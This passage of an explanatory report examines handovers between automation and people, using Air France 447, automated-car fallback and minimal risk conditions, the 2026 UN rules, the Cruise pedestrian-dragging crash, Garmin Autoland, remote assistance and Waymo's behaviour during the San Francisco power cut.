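A person can also take over almost at once and still lose control. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night and close to storm clouds. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed from normal to alternate law, which removed the aircraft's protection against stalling. All 228 people on board died.

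The French accident investigators set out the sequence in BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up |
| 5 s | The stall warning sounded briefly, then again |
| 11 s | The other pilot called out the loss of the speeds, then alternate law |
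| 31 s | The left-hand airspeed display became correct again, with the aircraft near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 46 s | The stall warning began to sound continuously; the pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling up |
| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returned, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hit the sea |

The crew completed the first stages of the takeover quickly. The autopilot's alarm was loud, and the pilot flying responded at once. But none of the three pilots ever identified the stall, and they had physical control of the aircraft for more than four minutes without understanding what it was doing.

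The aircraft's condition at the handover added to the difficulty. The autopilot had been countering turbulence, and in the two seconds after it disconnected, the aircraft rolled from level to more than 8 degrees. The automatic throttle had just reduced thrust to slow the aircraft slightly, and when it disconnected, it left the engines at 84% of their rated fan speed, although level flight needed 95%. The pilot flying had to correct the roll at high altitude, with more sensitive roll control than he was used to, and his large control movements kept the aircraft rocking from side to side.

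Even so, the aircraft didn't need a drastic response. When BEA simulated the first minute with no pilot input, the aircraft gradually rolled left, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed. The pilot's inputs were the main cause of the climb that led to the stall. BEA suggests that being startled by the alarm can explain his first pull on the stick, but it found no single explanation for why he kept pulling.

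The displays made it hard to work out the problem. The aircraft's computers had rejected the airspeed readings, but the message screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, without naming the cause. It showed a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think flying too fast was the main danger. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times. Just before the continuous stall warning began, it was indicating a slight climb.

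Later the stall warning became misleading. The system treated its angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then pulled the nose back up and the warning stopped.

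BEA also examined thirteen other flights on which A330s or the closely related A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, but every aircraft stayed within its safe flight limits. Apart from five deliberate descents, the crews kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, though BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the official procedure, which calls for set values of pitch and thrust. Four crews didn't recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed.

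These flights are good evidence that pilots can manage such a handover, but not that they can do so reliably. BEA could study only the events for which airlines had supplied enough data. Even in a random sample, thirteen successes out of thirteen would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five. Crews also weren't using the procedure for these events, and nobody acted on this. The airline, Airbus and the authorities regarded the risk as under control because the procedure existed and no aircraft had gone badly off course.

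### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem 26 years before the accident. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argues that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

Her argument is based on what the operator needs for that job. The first requirement is manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring only, the experienced operator may have become inexperienced again. They also can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own mistakes. The pilot on Air France 447 may have had similar trouble separating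 the turbulence from the effects of his own inputs.

The operator also needs to know how the process works in general and what it is doing now. People remember general knowledge better if they use it often. Knowledge of the current state takes time to build, and Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without this preparation. The captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit a minute and a half into the emergency and had to start from what two confused colleagues could tell him.

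Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't monitor for rare events for more than about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to write down readings doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She also objects to graceful degradation in automatic systems. A controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control, so she wants automation to "fail obviously". The objection is strong against a system that degrades silently, but much weaker against one that loses capability in planned steps and alerts the operator to each one.

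In *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch reassesses Bainbridge's paper and finds her concerns still relevant. A 2025 study by Rayo and colleagues supports this. They re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, tracing what the automation did in each. Woods (2025) lists their findings in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. Automated systems sometimes counteracted or overruled the crew's attempts to fix a problem. One system could hide another's misbehaviour, or compensate for it until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Crews could be unsure which functions they controlled and which the automation still controlled.

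Crews who had difficulty changing the automation's settings could face "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control". For example, if a car has a slowly deflating tyre that pulls it to the right, the automation steers a little further to the left each minute to compensate. When it reaches its limit and disengages, the driver suddenly has to supply the whole correction, with the tyre nearly flat and little time left. If the car had reported the growing correction after the first minute, the driver could have taken over while the car was still easy to steer.

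Eighteen cases studied by Rayo and colleagues show that the same automation can cause a problem and then make it harder for the crew to solve. They also found that crews played a central part in resolving these problems, by switching systems off or changing how they worked together. The cases can't be used to estimate how often handovers fail, because something had already gone wrong in all of them.

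### When a person is worth having

This ability to improvise is the main argument for handing control to a person. Designers can write procedures only for situations they have thought of, but a person can combine general knowledge with what they see. The thirteen crews kept control without the procedure written for them, and in Austin human drivers got past the flooded stretch that had stopped a Waymo. Bainbridge points out that procedures can't cover everything, so operators have to fill the gaps, yet their employers train them to follow instructions.

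The argument against handing control to a person is that they get it when the situation is hardest and they have had the least practice. In a car, the automation handles the easy driving, so the driver no longer drives much. When a request to take over comes, something unusual is happening, and the driver has to understand it faster than someone who had been driving all along.

Both arguments are sound, and the choice between them depends largely on time. Bainbridge advises shutting a process down automatically where this is simple and cheap. People can manage the shutdown if the process can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the process.

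The motorway car has about four seconds before it must brake, so it belongs in the last group. Once it has stopped in a safe place, a person, who could be a remote helper, has minutes to decide what to do next. Air France 447 suggests that the person must also know they have time. The crew had time, and the aircraft would have stayed close to level for at least the first minute without their help, but they had no indication of this. A designer can make a handover safer by first putting the system into a state where a slow response does no harm, and then telling the person that they can wait.

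### Earlier warning and gradual transfer

An earlier warning works well for limits known in advance. If the car's operating domain ends at a motorway exit, the car can warn the driver minutes ahead and stop before the exit if nobody responds. But it can't warn the driver about an unforeseen object until its sensors detect the object. To allow a 10-second takeover at a constant 30 metres per second, the car would have to detect the object 427.5 metres away.

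Detecting things further away also means acting on weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms. Pakdamanian and colleagues warn that frequent alarms can startle drivers and increase their stress. A car could ask the driver only to look up when the evidence is weak, and to take over if the evidence gets stronger. The driver would then complete the first two stages before the takeover request, and a false alarm would require only a glance at the road.

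In a gradual transfer, the automation gives up its functions one at a time. In December 2025, Germany and the UK proposed that the new UN rules let an automated driving system fall back to assisted driving, according to a list of documents at GlobalAutoRegs. The driver would become responsible for driving but might still have help staying in the lane and keeping a distance. This should make the transfer smoother, since the driver wouldn't have to steer without help while still working out the situation.

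When a car hands over control in steps, the driver may not know which functions are still automated, as may have happened to the Tesla drivers who switched off only the automatic steering. The car therefore has to make each step obvious, and there should probably be only one or two steps. It also shouldn't give up a function until the driver has shown that they are performing it.

Some operators have the opposite problem and don't want to give up any automation. SKYbrary's aviation-safety page *Cockpit Automation* describes pilots who are fully confident only when using all of it and are reluctant to reduce it when something goes wrong. On two of BEA's thirteen flights, an autopilot was back on while relying on two airspeed readings that agreed but were both wrong.

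### Attention monitoring and practice

A camera that tracks the eyes and head can show whether a driver is awake and looking at the road. Pakdamanian and colleagues also want to predict whether the driver will respond, how long they will take and how well they will drive, using body sensors, a questionnaire and data from the car. If the predicted takeover time were longer than the warning the car could give, the car could tell a driver who is reading to put the book down.

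They report that earlier systems predicted takeover time or quality with 61% to 79% accuracy, which they consider too low for practical use. Wrongly predicting that a driver will respond quickly is more serious than wrongly predicting a slow response, because the car may then rely on someone who isn't ready rather than just interrupt their reading.

Monitoring is much more reliable for showing that a driver can't take over than for showing that they can. Closed eyes are good evidence that someone can't take over in four seconds, so the car can slow down early and prepare to stop without them. But a driver whose eyes are open may still be unable to take over. The pilots of Air France 447 were watching their instruments and showed no objective signs of fatigue on the cockpit recording, so an attention monitor would have detected few problems.

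To prevent the loss of manual skill, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that isn't possible. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she recommends training operators in general strategies, with practice on rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't.

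The Air France crew's training fell well short of this. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the months before the accident, but it didn't include the many messages they faced on the flight. The two co-pilots had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in sessions where they expected the warning, and had no experience of flying by hand at cruising altitude. The BEA concludes that a familiar scenario can't reproduce the effect of surprise on individual pilots or on their teamwork.

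In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design, which they say can add to the problems they are meant to solve. Training pilots on only one version of a failure could do this if they come to expect the real failure to look the same. Varied and unannounced exercises reduce that risk, but they cost more and can't cover every combination of symptoms.

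Airlines can require their pilots to practise, whereas car owners usually have no further training after their driving test. Suppose an automated car needs its driver to take over urgently once every 50,000 kilometres. An owner who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would get a request about every three years. Making the car twice as reliable would halve the number of requests, but the owner would then have nearly seven years between them to get out of practice.

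## Stopping safely without a person

If the driver doesn't answer a takeover request, or the car has no driver, the car has to end the trip by itself. It performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which aims to reach a stopped state called the minimal risk condition. The manoeuvre depends on the road and on what still works. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), for example, a car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged front laser scanner might simply stop.

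### Three places to stop

The motorway car can stop in its lane, on the shoulder, or at a better place further on, such as a service area. The table compares the three under these assumptions. To stop in its lane, the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared. To stop on the shoulder, it slows to 20 metres per second, spends 30 seconds finding a gap in traffic and an empty stretch of shoulder, and then brakes gently. To reach the service area, it drives 10 kilometres at 20 metres per second.

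| Where it stops | What must still work | Time and distance | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | 8 s, 128 m | Drivers behind, then the passengers and anyone who comes to help |
| On the shoulder | The same, plus propulsion and a reliable view of the next lane and the shoulder | 45 s, 825 m | Drivers in any lane it crosses, then the passengers, beside fast traffic |
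| At the service area | Nearly everything that normal driving needs | About 8 minutes, 10 km | Everyone it meets on the way, but hardly anyone once it has parked |

Stopping in the lane takes the least time, but the danger continues for as long as the car stays there. If 1,200 vehicles an hour use the lane and a recovery truck takes 20 minutes, about 400 drivers will come up behind the car. A designer therefore has to add up two risks:

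total risk = (risk per second while moving × seconds moving) + (risk per second once stopped × seconds stopped).

Suppose standing in the lane is ten times as dangerous per second as standing on the shoulder. Reaching the shoulder takes 37 more seconds of driving but removes nine-tenths of the risk of a 20-minute wait. The shoulder is the better choice unless driving the impaired car is more than 29 times as dangerous per second as standing in the lane. If help could clear the lane in two minutes, that threshold would fall to about 3 times.

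The service area is harder to justify. Even if parking there removed all the remaining risk, it would be better than the shoulder only if each second of impaired driving were less than about a quarter as dangerous as a second standing in the lane. That might be true of a car with one failed camera, but it is unlikely for a car that can't interpret the road ahead. Such a car also can't estimate how dangerous its driving has become, so designers have to set most of these preferences in advance.

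### When the lane is the only choice

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry working document, divides the end states into two categories. In "park vehicle", the car leaves the driving lane, which requires steering, braking, propulsion and the ability to detect and respond to its surroundings. "Stop in path" requires only a controlled stop in the car's lane or along its current course.

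The consortium prefers parking, but lists cases where stopping in path may be the best or only option, including a broken axle, crash damage, a sudden white-out, redundant sensors that contradict each other, and a flooded or blocked road with no usable shoulder.

In another of its cases, the main power supply fails in stop-and-go traffic, and the car may not reach the side of the road before its reserve power runs out. Suppose the reserve lasts 90 seconds and the car needs 10 to stop and secure itself. It can look for a gap for at most 80 seconds before it has to stop where it is. Stopping too early blocks a lane needlessly, but if the car keeps looking for too long, it may lose power while still moving. The consortium didn't say how long a car should keep looking, and asked standards writers to develop criteria.

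It did set two conditions that apply whatever the cause. The car must always be able to make a controlled stop, even during the fallback, so a car that can travel at 120 km/h has to keep enough power in reserve to brake from that speed. Whatever holds the car still afterwards must also work without power.

Sometimes the automation can't carry out even the simpler stop. The consortium gives the example of a swarm of insects that blinds several sensors at once. The vehicle then relies on a failure mitigation strategy, such as a basic braking function. Braking blindly in the lane is better than rolling on until the car hits something, though drivers behind can't distinguish it from a planned stop.

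The consortium wants everyone to accept a stop in path as a valid minimal risk condition in the cases it lists. That is reasonable in that a car may have to stop this way. But in a white-out, as in the hailstorm, even the best available stop may leave the car's passengers in serious danger from the traffic behind.

### A minimal risk condition may still be dangerous

A minimal risk condition only has to reduce the risk of carrying on, so it may not be a safe state, which poses no unreasonable risk. The Waymo that pulled over into a flooded car park in Atlanta, for example, was out of the traffic but still in the water. BSI's January 2020 definition of a minimal risk condition required a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised", but since June 2020 the definition has referred only to reducing the risk.

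Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, describes a deeper problem with the definition in SAE J3016 in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help, but J3016 lets that condition vary with the system's own limitations. If a system can only stop in its lane, then stopping in its lane is its minimal risk condition, and it always meets the requirement. Any car that reliably stops when its driver doesn't respond would therefore count as Level 4, and no system would count as Level 3.

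Smith proposes two terms in place of one. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state the car can reach, given the limits of its automation, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. An assessor can find the expected condition by imagining a perfectly working driving system in the same vehicle at the same spot and asking where it would stop.

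| Event | Attainable | Expected | Has the automation failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | In the lane | In the lane | No |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | In the lane | In the lane | No |
| A collision with a deer destroys the sensors that would show whether the way to the shoulder is clear | In the lane | On the shoulder | Yes |

After hitting the deer, the car should stop in its lane, because driving blindly towards the shoulder would be worse. Smith says its developer still can't count the stop as a success. But he doesn't think this failure necessarily means the design was bad, since engineers plan for some failures.

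The motorway car is the same kind of case as the deer. Its wheels and brakes work and the shoulder may be empty, so if it has to stop in its lane, the cause is its software. The consortium, by contrast, would count a controlled stop in the lane after a large-scale sensor conflict as a minimal risk condition, even if a working system could have reached the shoulder.

Smith's expected condition also stays the same however modest a car's design is, so a car whose manufacturer leaves out the backup power supply fails to meet it more often. Shinde and colleagues' measure misses modest designs because it compares what a car can achieve with what its makers claimed for the design. A car whose makers claim only that it will stop in its lane has no shortfall by that measure.

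It can be hard to decide where the automation ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. Smith asks whether a brake actuator is part of the driving system, and whether the answer changes if an ordinary car would have the same part. In a vehicle designed to have no driver, the automation is closely integrated with the rest of the vehicle. A developer who wanted a better record could classify a failed part as belonging to the vehicle rather than the automation, so an assessor should have each component assigned to one or the other before any incident occurs.

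### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. Regulation 185 will take longer, because a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the parties six months to object. The regulation cannot take effect if more than a fifth of them object.

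The rules call the end state a "mitigated risk condition", a weaker term than "minimal". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance, the rules set out when a car must reach this condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the car is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and possibly the hazard lights. Examples of end states include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, and driving to the nearest parking spot. All three rows of the first table would therefore qualify, so the rules are closer to Smith's attainable condition than to his expected one.

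In September 2026 the UK gave the drafting group a paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, on open questions that include how to define the condition. The paper's reasons for entering the condition are a collision, a fault, a remote command to end operation, departure from the operating domain, and a failed handover.

The duties depend partly on whether the automated feature relies on a fallback user, a person who must be ready to take over. If it does, the car must keep checking that this person is awake and correctly seated. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the principle in its comments on an early draft but complained that neither term was precise enough. If the handover fails, the car must reach the mitigated risk condition by itself.

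A feature without a fallback user can't pass the problem to a person, even when people are on board. In April 2026 SAE, the engineering body behind J3016, proposed guidance to correct a suggestion that such features could meet a lower standard. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises the guidance as requiring features with or without a fallback user to obey the traffic rules and aim to stop in a safe location after leaving the operating domain.

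The rules are weakest on what counts as a "safe location". In another paper that month, SAE noted that the regulation doesn't define an "unsafe stop location" or require manufacturers to report stopping in one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A fleet that often stopped in live lanes could therefore record each stop as a successful fallback.

To close another gap, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in October that a car should go straight to its fallback when a person doesn't have enough time to take over. This would apply to the motorway car, which has about four seconds before it must brake.

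An annex to the global regulation also gives a figure of 4 metres per second squared, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* describes as a deceleration threshold. The figure appears in two rows of a table that also specify fallback to a mitigated risk condition, so it seems to apply to the cases in that table and not to all braking by an automated car. UN Regulation 157 already uses the same number for minimal risk manoeuvres, in which a car should aim to brake no harder than that, except very briefly or after a severe failure.

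This kind of limit protects the people behind. Suppose a driver follows the motorway car at 30 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car ahead brakes at 4, the follower needs a gap of about 14 metres to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 8, the follower needs about 64 metres, which is more than a two-second gap at that speed. But gentler braking requires more room in front. The motorway car would stop in about 71 metres at 8 metres per second squared, but would need 127.5 at 4. There is good reason to exceed the limit when a collision is imminent, but not when the car is only ending its trip.

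The early draft required the car to remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent", such as a police officer, directed it to move. The Alliance objected that in many parts of the United States such a person may be far away. A 2023 crash in San Francisco is a good argument for the rule, although it does look inflexible.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

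Cruise commissioned the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the technical causes, and published Exponent's findings in January 2024 with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman (2024), who based his analysis on the two reports, notes that the technical one is redacted. Smith (2024) adds that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The public account may therefore leave things out, although Exponent's findings are unflattering to Cruise.

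The Cruise car correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. It detected that the other car had hit her, and slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her itself. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car couldn't have predicted the accident. The woman then fell out of view of its laser-based object detection, as Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports.

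From that point, the car misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and its own location, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*. The car classified the collision as a side impact.

That label determined what the car did next. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Cruise explained that the car chose its response based on the characteristics of the collision, including who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Because it had classified this collision as a side impact, the car headed for the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise acknowledged that the same error could occur whenever a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

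Pulling over is usually a good manoeuvre. The consortium prefers it and Smith expects it, and after a scrape along the door it clears the lane and protects everyone. In this case it caused harm because the car chose it based on a wrong diagnosis and did not have to check that diagnosis before moving.

How sure should a car be before it moves? Let q be the probability that someone is trapped under it, H the harm of moving if so, and S the harm that moving avoids if nobody is there. Moving is the better choice only if

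qH < (1 − q)S, which means q < S/(S + H).

If dragging someone is a thousand times as bad as blocking a city lane, the car should move only if q is below about 0.1%. On a motorway, where a stationary car is in much more danger, H might be only 50 times S, which would raise the limit to about 2%. A classifier that is right about side impacts 99 times in 100 could therefore be good enough for the motorway but not for the street.

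The car also didn't use the fact that a person it had been tracking disappeared from its view at the moment of the collision. A rule that a car may not move until it has accounted for everyone it was tracking just before an impact would probably have kept this one still, even with the collision wrongly classified. The draft UN rule gets the same result without any tracking, by making the car stay put after every collision. However, a car that had a minor scrape on a fast road would then have to wait in a live lane.

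Anyone judging the exit also needed to know about the second movement. In early communication with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents that Fortune (2024) described. The car had stopped, but it then moved again as part of its fallback.

### Landing without a pilot

Some light aircraft have a system that can end a flight with nobody at the controls. Garmin's Autoland, first certified in 2020, works through a fixed sequence:

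1. A passenger presses a button, or the system activates itself because the pilot appears not to be responding.
2. It chooses an airport within range, taking account of the runway, the weather, the terrain and the fuel.
3. It tells air traffic control what is happening by automated radio messages, and shows the passengers instructions on the cockpit screens.
4. It flies to the airport, descends and configures the aircraft for landing.
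5. It lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines.

Autoland's first reported use in an emergency was on 20 December 2025. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes a Garmin statement confirming the activation and the successful landing. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. At 23,000 feet it lost cabin pressure, and Autoland activated automatically. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the pilots were conscious but chose to leave it on and monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. The aircraft landed near Denver with no injuries. It dated from 1984, and a workshop had installed Autoland only in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine.

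Autoland also had the wrong diagnosis. It reported "pilot incapacitation" by radio, according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, and the first news reports repeated this. Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) reported that the operator later said both pilots had been capable throughout. The mistake did not harm the aircraft, because landing at a suitable airport is a good response to lost cabin pressure whether the pilots are unconscious or merely busy. Designers can look for manoeuvres that work even if the diagnosis is wrong, which matters most in unforeseen situations, where the diagnosis is least reliable. After a collision on a slow street, that means staying still rather than pulling over.

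One landing is little evidence of reliability, and it didn't test the hardest case, since two capable pilots could have taken over at any time. US authorities were still reviewing the event in late December.

Autoland also has advantages that a car lacks. Because it replaces only the pilot, it can count on working engines, flight controls and navigation. It resembles the car that drives on to a service area, except that controllers can move other traffic out of its way and it lands on a runway built for the purpose. It usually has many minutes to get there, whereas the car has only four seconds before it has to brake, which is too little time for anyone to clear a motorway lane.

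## What happens after the stop

After Autoland lands an aircraft and shuts down its engines, the aircraft is still on the runway, and nobody else can land there until airport staff move it. A car that has stopped by itself also has to be moved, usually with no controller to hold back the traffic. Most of Kröger and Brettin's paper is about this task. They complain that current regulations and research often don't cover what happens after the stop, and as far as they know, nobody had previously examined how a car should get back into traffic after stopping.

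### From standstill to a decision

Their analysis covers privately owned cars, with a remote operator who takes charge after the stop. The operator first has to find out why the car stopped, because the cause determines what can happen next. A car that stopped for heavy rain may be able to continue once the rain passes, but one with a failed steering motor needs repair. The operator can check the car's own report, but it can be wrong. The Cruise car reported a side impact, so an operator who relied on that report would have had no reason to look under the car.

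The operator then has to check the car's condition. If a component caused the stop, a self-check may show whether it is working again. But the motorway car would pass every self-check and still be unable to interpret the object ahead, so someone has to look at the scene as well. Partial faults are also difficult to handle, because a car that has lost one of its two power supplies may drive normally but has no backup if the second one fails.

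The operator can leave the car where it is, send it back into traffic, have it drive slowly to a better place, or call a recovery truck. According to Kröger and Brettin, the choice depends on where the car stopped and why.

| Where the car stopped | After a fault | After leaving its operating domain or meeting something unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| In a motorway lane | Find out whether it can limp to the shoulder | Check immediately whether it can continue the trip |
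| On a motorway shoulder | Compare the danger of waiting with that of driving on or limping to the exit | See whether conditions have improved, then decide whether rejoining fast traffic is worth the risk |
| In a lane on a slower road | Move it aside, unless moving it adds to the danger | Move it slowly to the side, unless driving outside its domain is too risky |
| Beside a slower road | Arrange a repair or a tow | Resume the trip once the cause has gone |

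Rejoining a motorway from the shoulder is difficult. A car that accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared needs 15 seconds and 225 metres to reach 30 metres per second. If the shoulder isn't clear for that distance, the car has to pull out slowly, while a driver coming up behind covers 450 metres in the same 15 seconds. For that driver to avoid braking, the gap has to be 225 metres plus a normal following distance. Kröger and Brettin therefore accept that an operator may leave a car on the shoulder even when it has no fault.

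Moving an impaired car can also be dangerous. The operator's connection could drop during the move, the fault could make the car swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who expect a stationary car may be confused when it moves. So an operator may have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest preventing this by restricting the operating domain to places where the car can make an acceptable stop. That might exclude a long tunnel with no emergency bays, for example, even if the car could drive through it without difficulty.

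### Who may let the car move

Under EU rules, a fully automated car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. In Germany, the operator reviews the manoeuvres that the car proposes and accepts one, or suggests another if the car requests one. In Switzerland, if the automation can't move the car, only a driver who is physically present may move it. The international standard ISO 23793-1 requires a person to be involved whenever a car resumes its trip.

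Kröger and Brettin find that some of these rules describe the operator's qualifications in great detail but hardly describe the operator's decision. None of the European, German, Swiss or US rules they examined explains how a car should return to normal driving or get to a garage after the stop. The EU leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's manual. The rules don't cover how to remove a car whose fault persists, or whether a car with a partial fault may drive a short distance. An operator who tells a faulty car to drive to the next exit therefore has little official guidance, and Kröger and Brettin warn that such choices could raise legal problems.

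The EU condition is also hard to apply to an unforeseen situation, because nobody can confirm that an unknown cause has gone. Requiring evidence that the car can handle the next stretch of road would be more practical.

To explore the decision in more detail, Kröger and Brettin drew "scenario trees" for five of the reasons a car might stop. Each tree starts with one cause, such as a failure of the internal power supply. It then branches at yes-or-no questions about what still works and what the operator can do, until every path ends in an outcome. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people. Their branches have no probabilities, so they show what could happen but not how often.

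In most of the cases, the car could start its manoeuvre safely and reach a stop. In a few, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits, so Kröger and Brettin ask whether someone outside the car needs to monitor it continuously. Many branches ended with the car temporarily back in traffic, sometimes with partly defective automation, which leaves the operator responsible for a car that isn't fully fit to drive. The trees also showed some cheap improvements, such as smarter door locks and safeguards to keep passengers from ending automated driving by accidentally touching the controls.

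### What a remote helper can and can't do

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the vehicle advice or confirmation, while the vehicle steers and brakes itself. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can advise a truck about situations such as an unusual road closure but can't drive it.

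Waymo's reply, published with Aurora's, describes a similar arrangement. Its helpers don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a question, a helper from a shared pool usually answers within seconds, and the car can use or reject the answer. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained helper prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph from the lane of a fast road onto the shoulder, but it had never used this outside training. Tesla gives its operators more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

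All of these arrangements need a working connection. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of about 80 to 300 milliseconds. A car going 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the delay matters a lot to someone steering it remotely. It matters much less to someone advising a stationary car, although the advice may be out of date if a cyclist has arrived in the meantime.

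The helper also needs to see the scene, and usually does so through the car's own sensors. Whatever impaired those sensors may therefore impair the helper's view too. Kröger and Brettin say the helper needs to see inside the car as well as around it, and needs other sources of information if the car can't supply any.

The third requirement is time. The operator may go from having almost nothing to do to handling a complicated problem within moments, perhaps for several cars at once, and Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes rather likely. This is the problem Bainbridge described, except that the operator is now further away. Aurora addresses it by requiring its trucks to remain safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the motorway, so a slow response only causes a delay.

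Finally, someone has to decide whose judgement prevails when the helper and the car disagree. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But US accident investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. A car can reject only advice that it recognises as wrong, and it often asks for help because it isn't sure. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith raises the opposite possibility, that a car might refuse all its helpers' suggestions and stay where it is.

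None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars request help. Waymo argued that the raw number is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because most requests are resolved before a helper answers. That may be true, but the number is essential for working out how many helpers a fleet needs.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car asked a remote helper to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller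 power cuts.

Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Signals began to fail at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. By about 5 p.m., requests for help were far above normal and the helpers were falling behind. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

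Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a car can't proceed without outside help for at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. Even if all of them were related, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings involved no such stop, so the cars mostly coped with the junctions.

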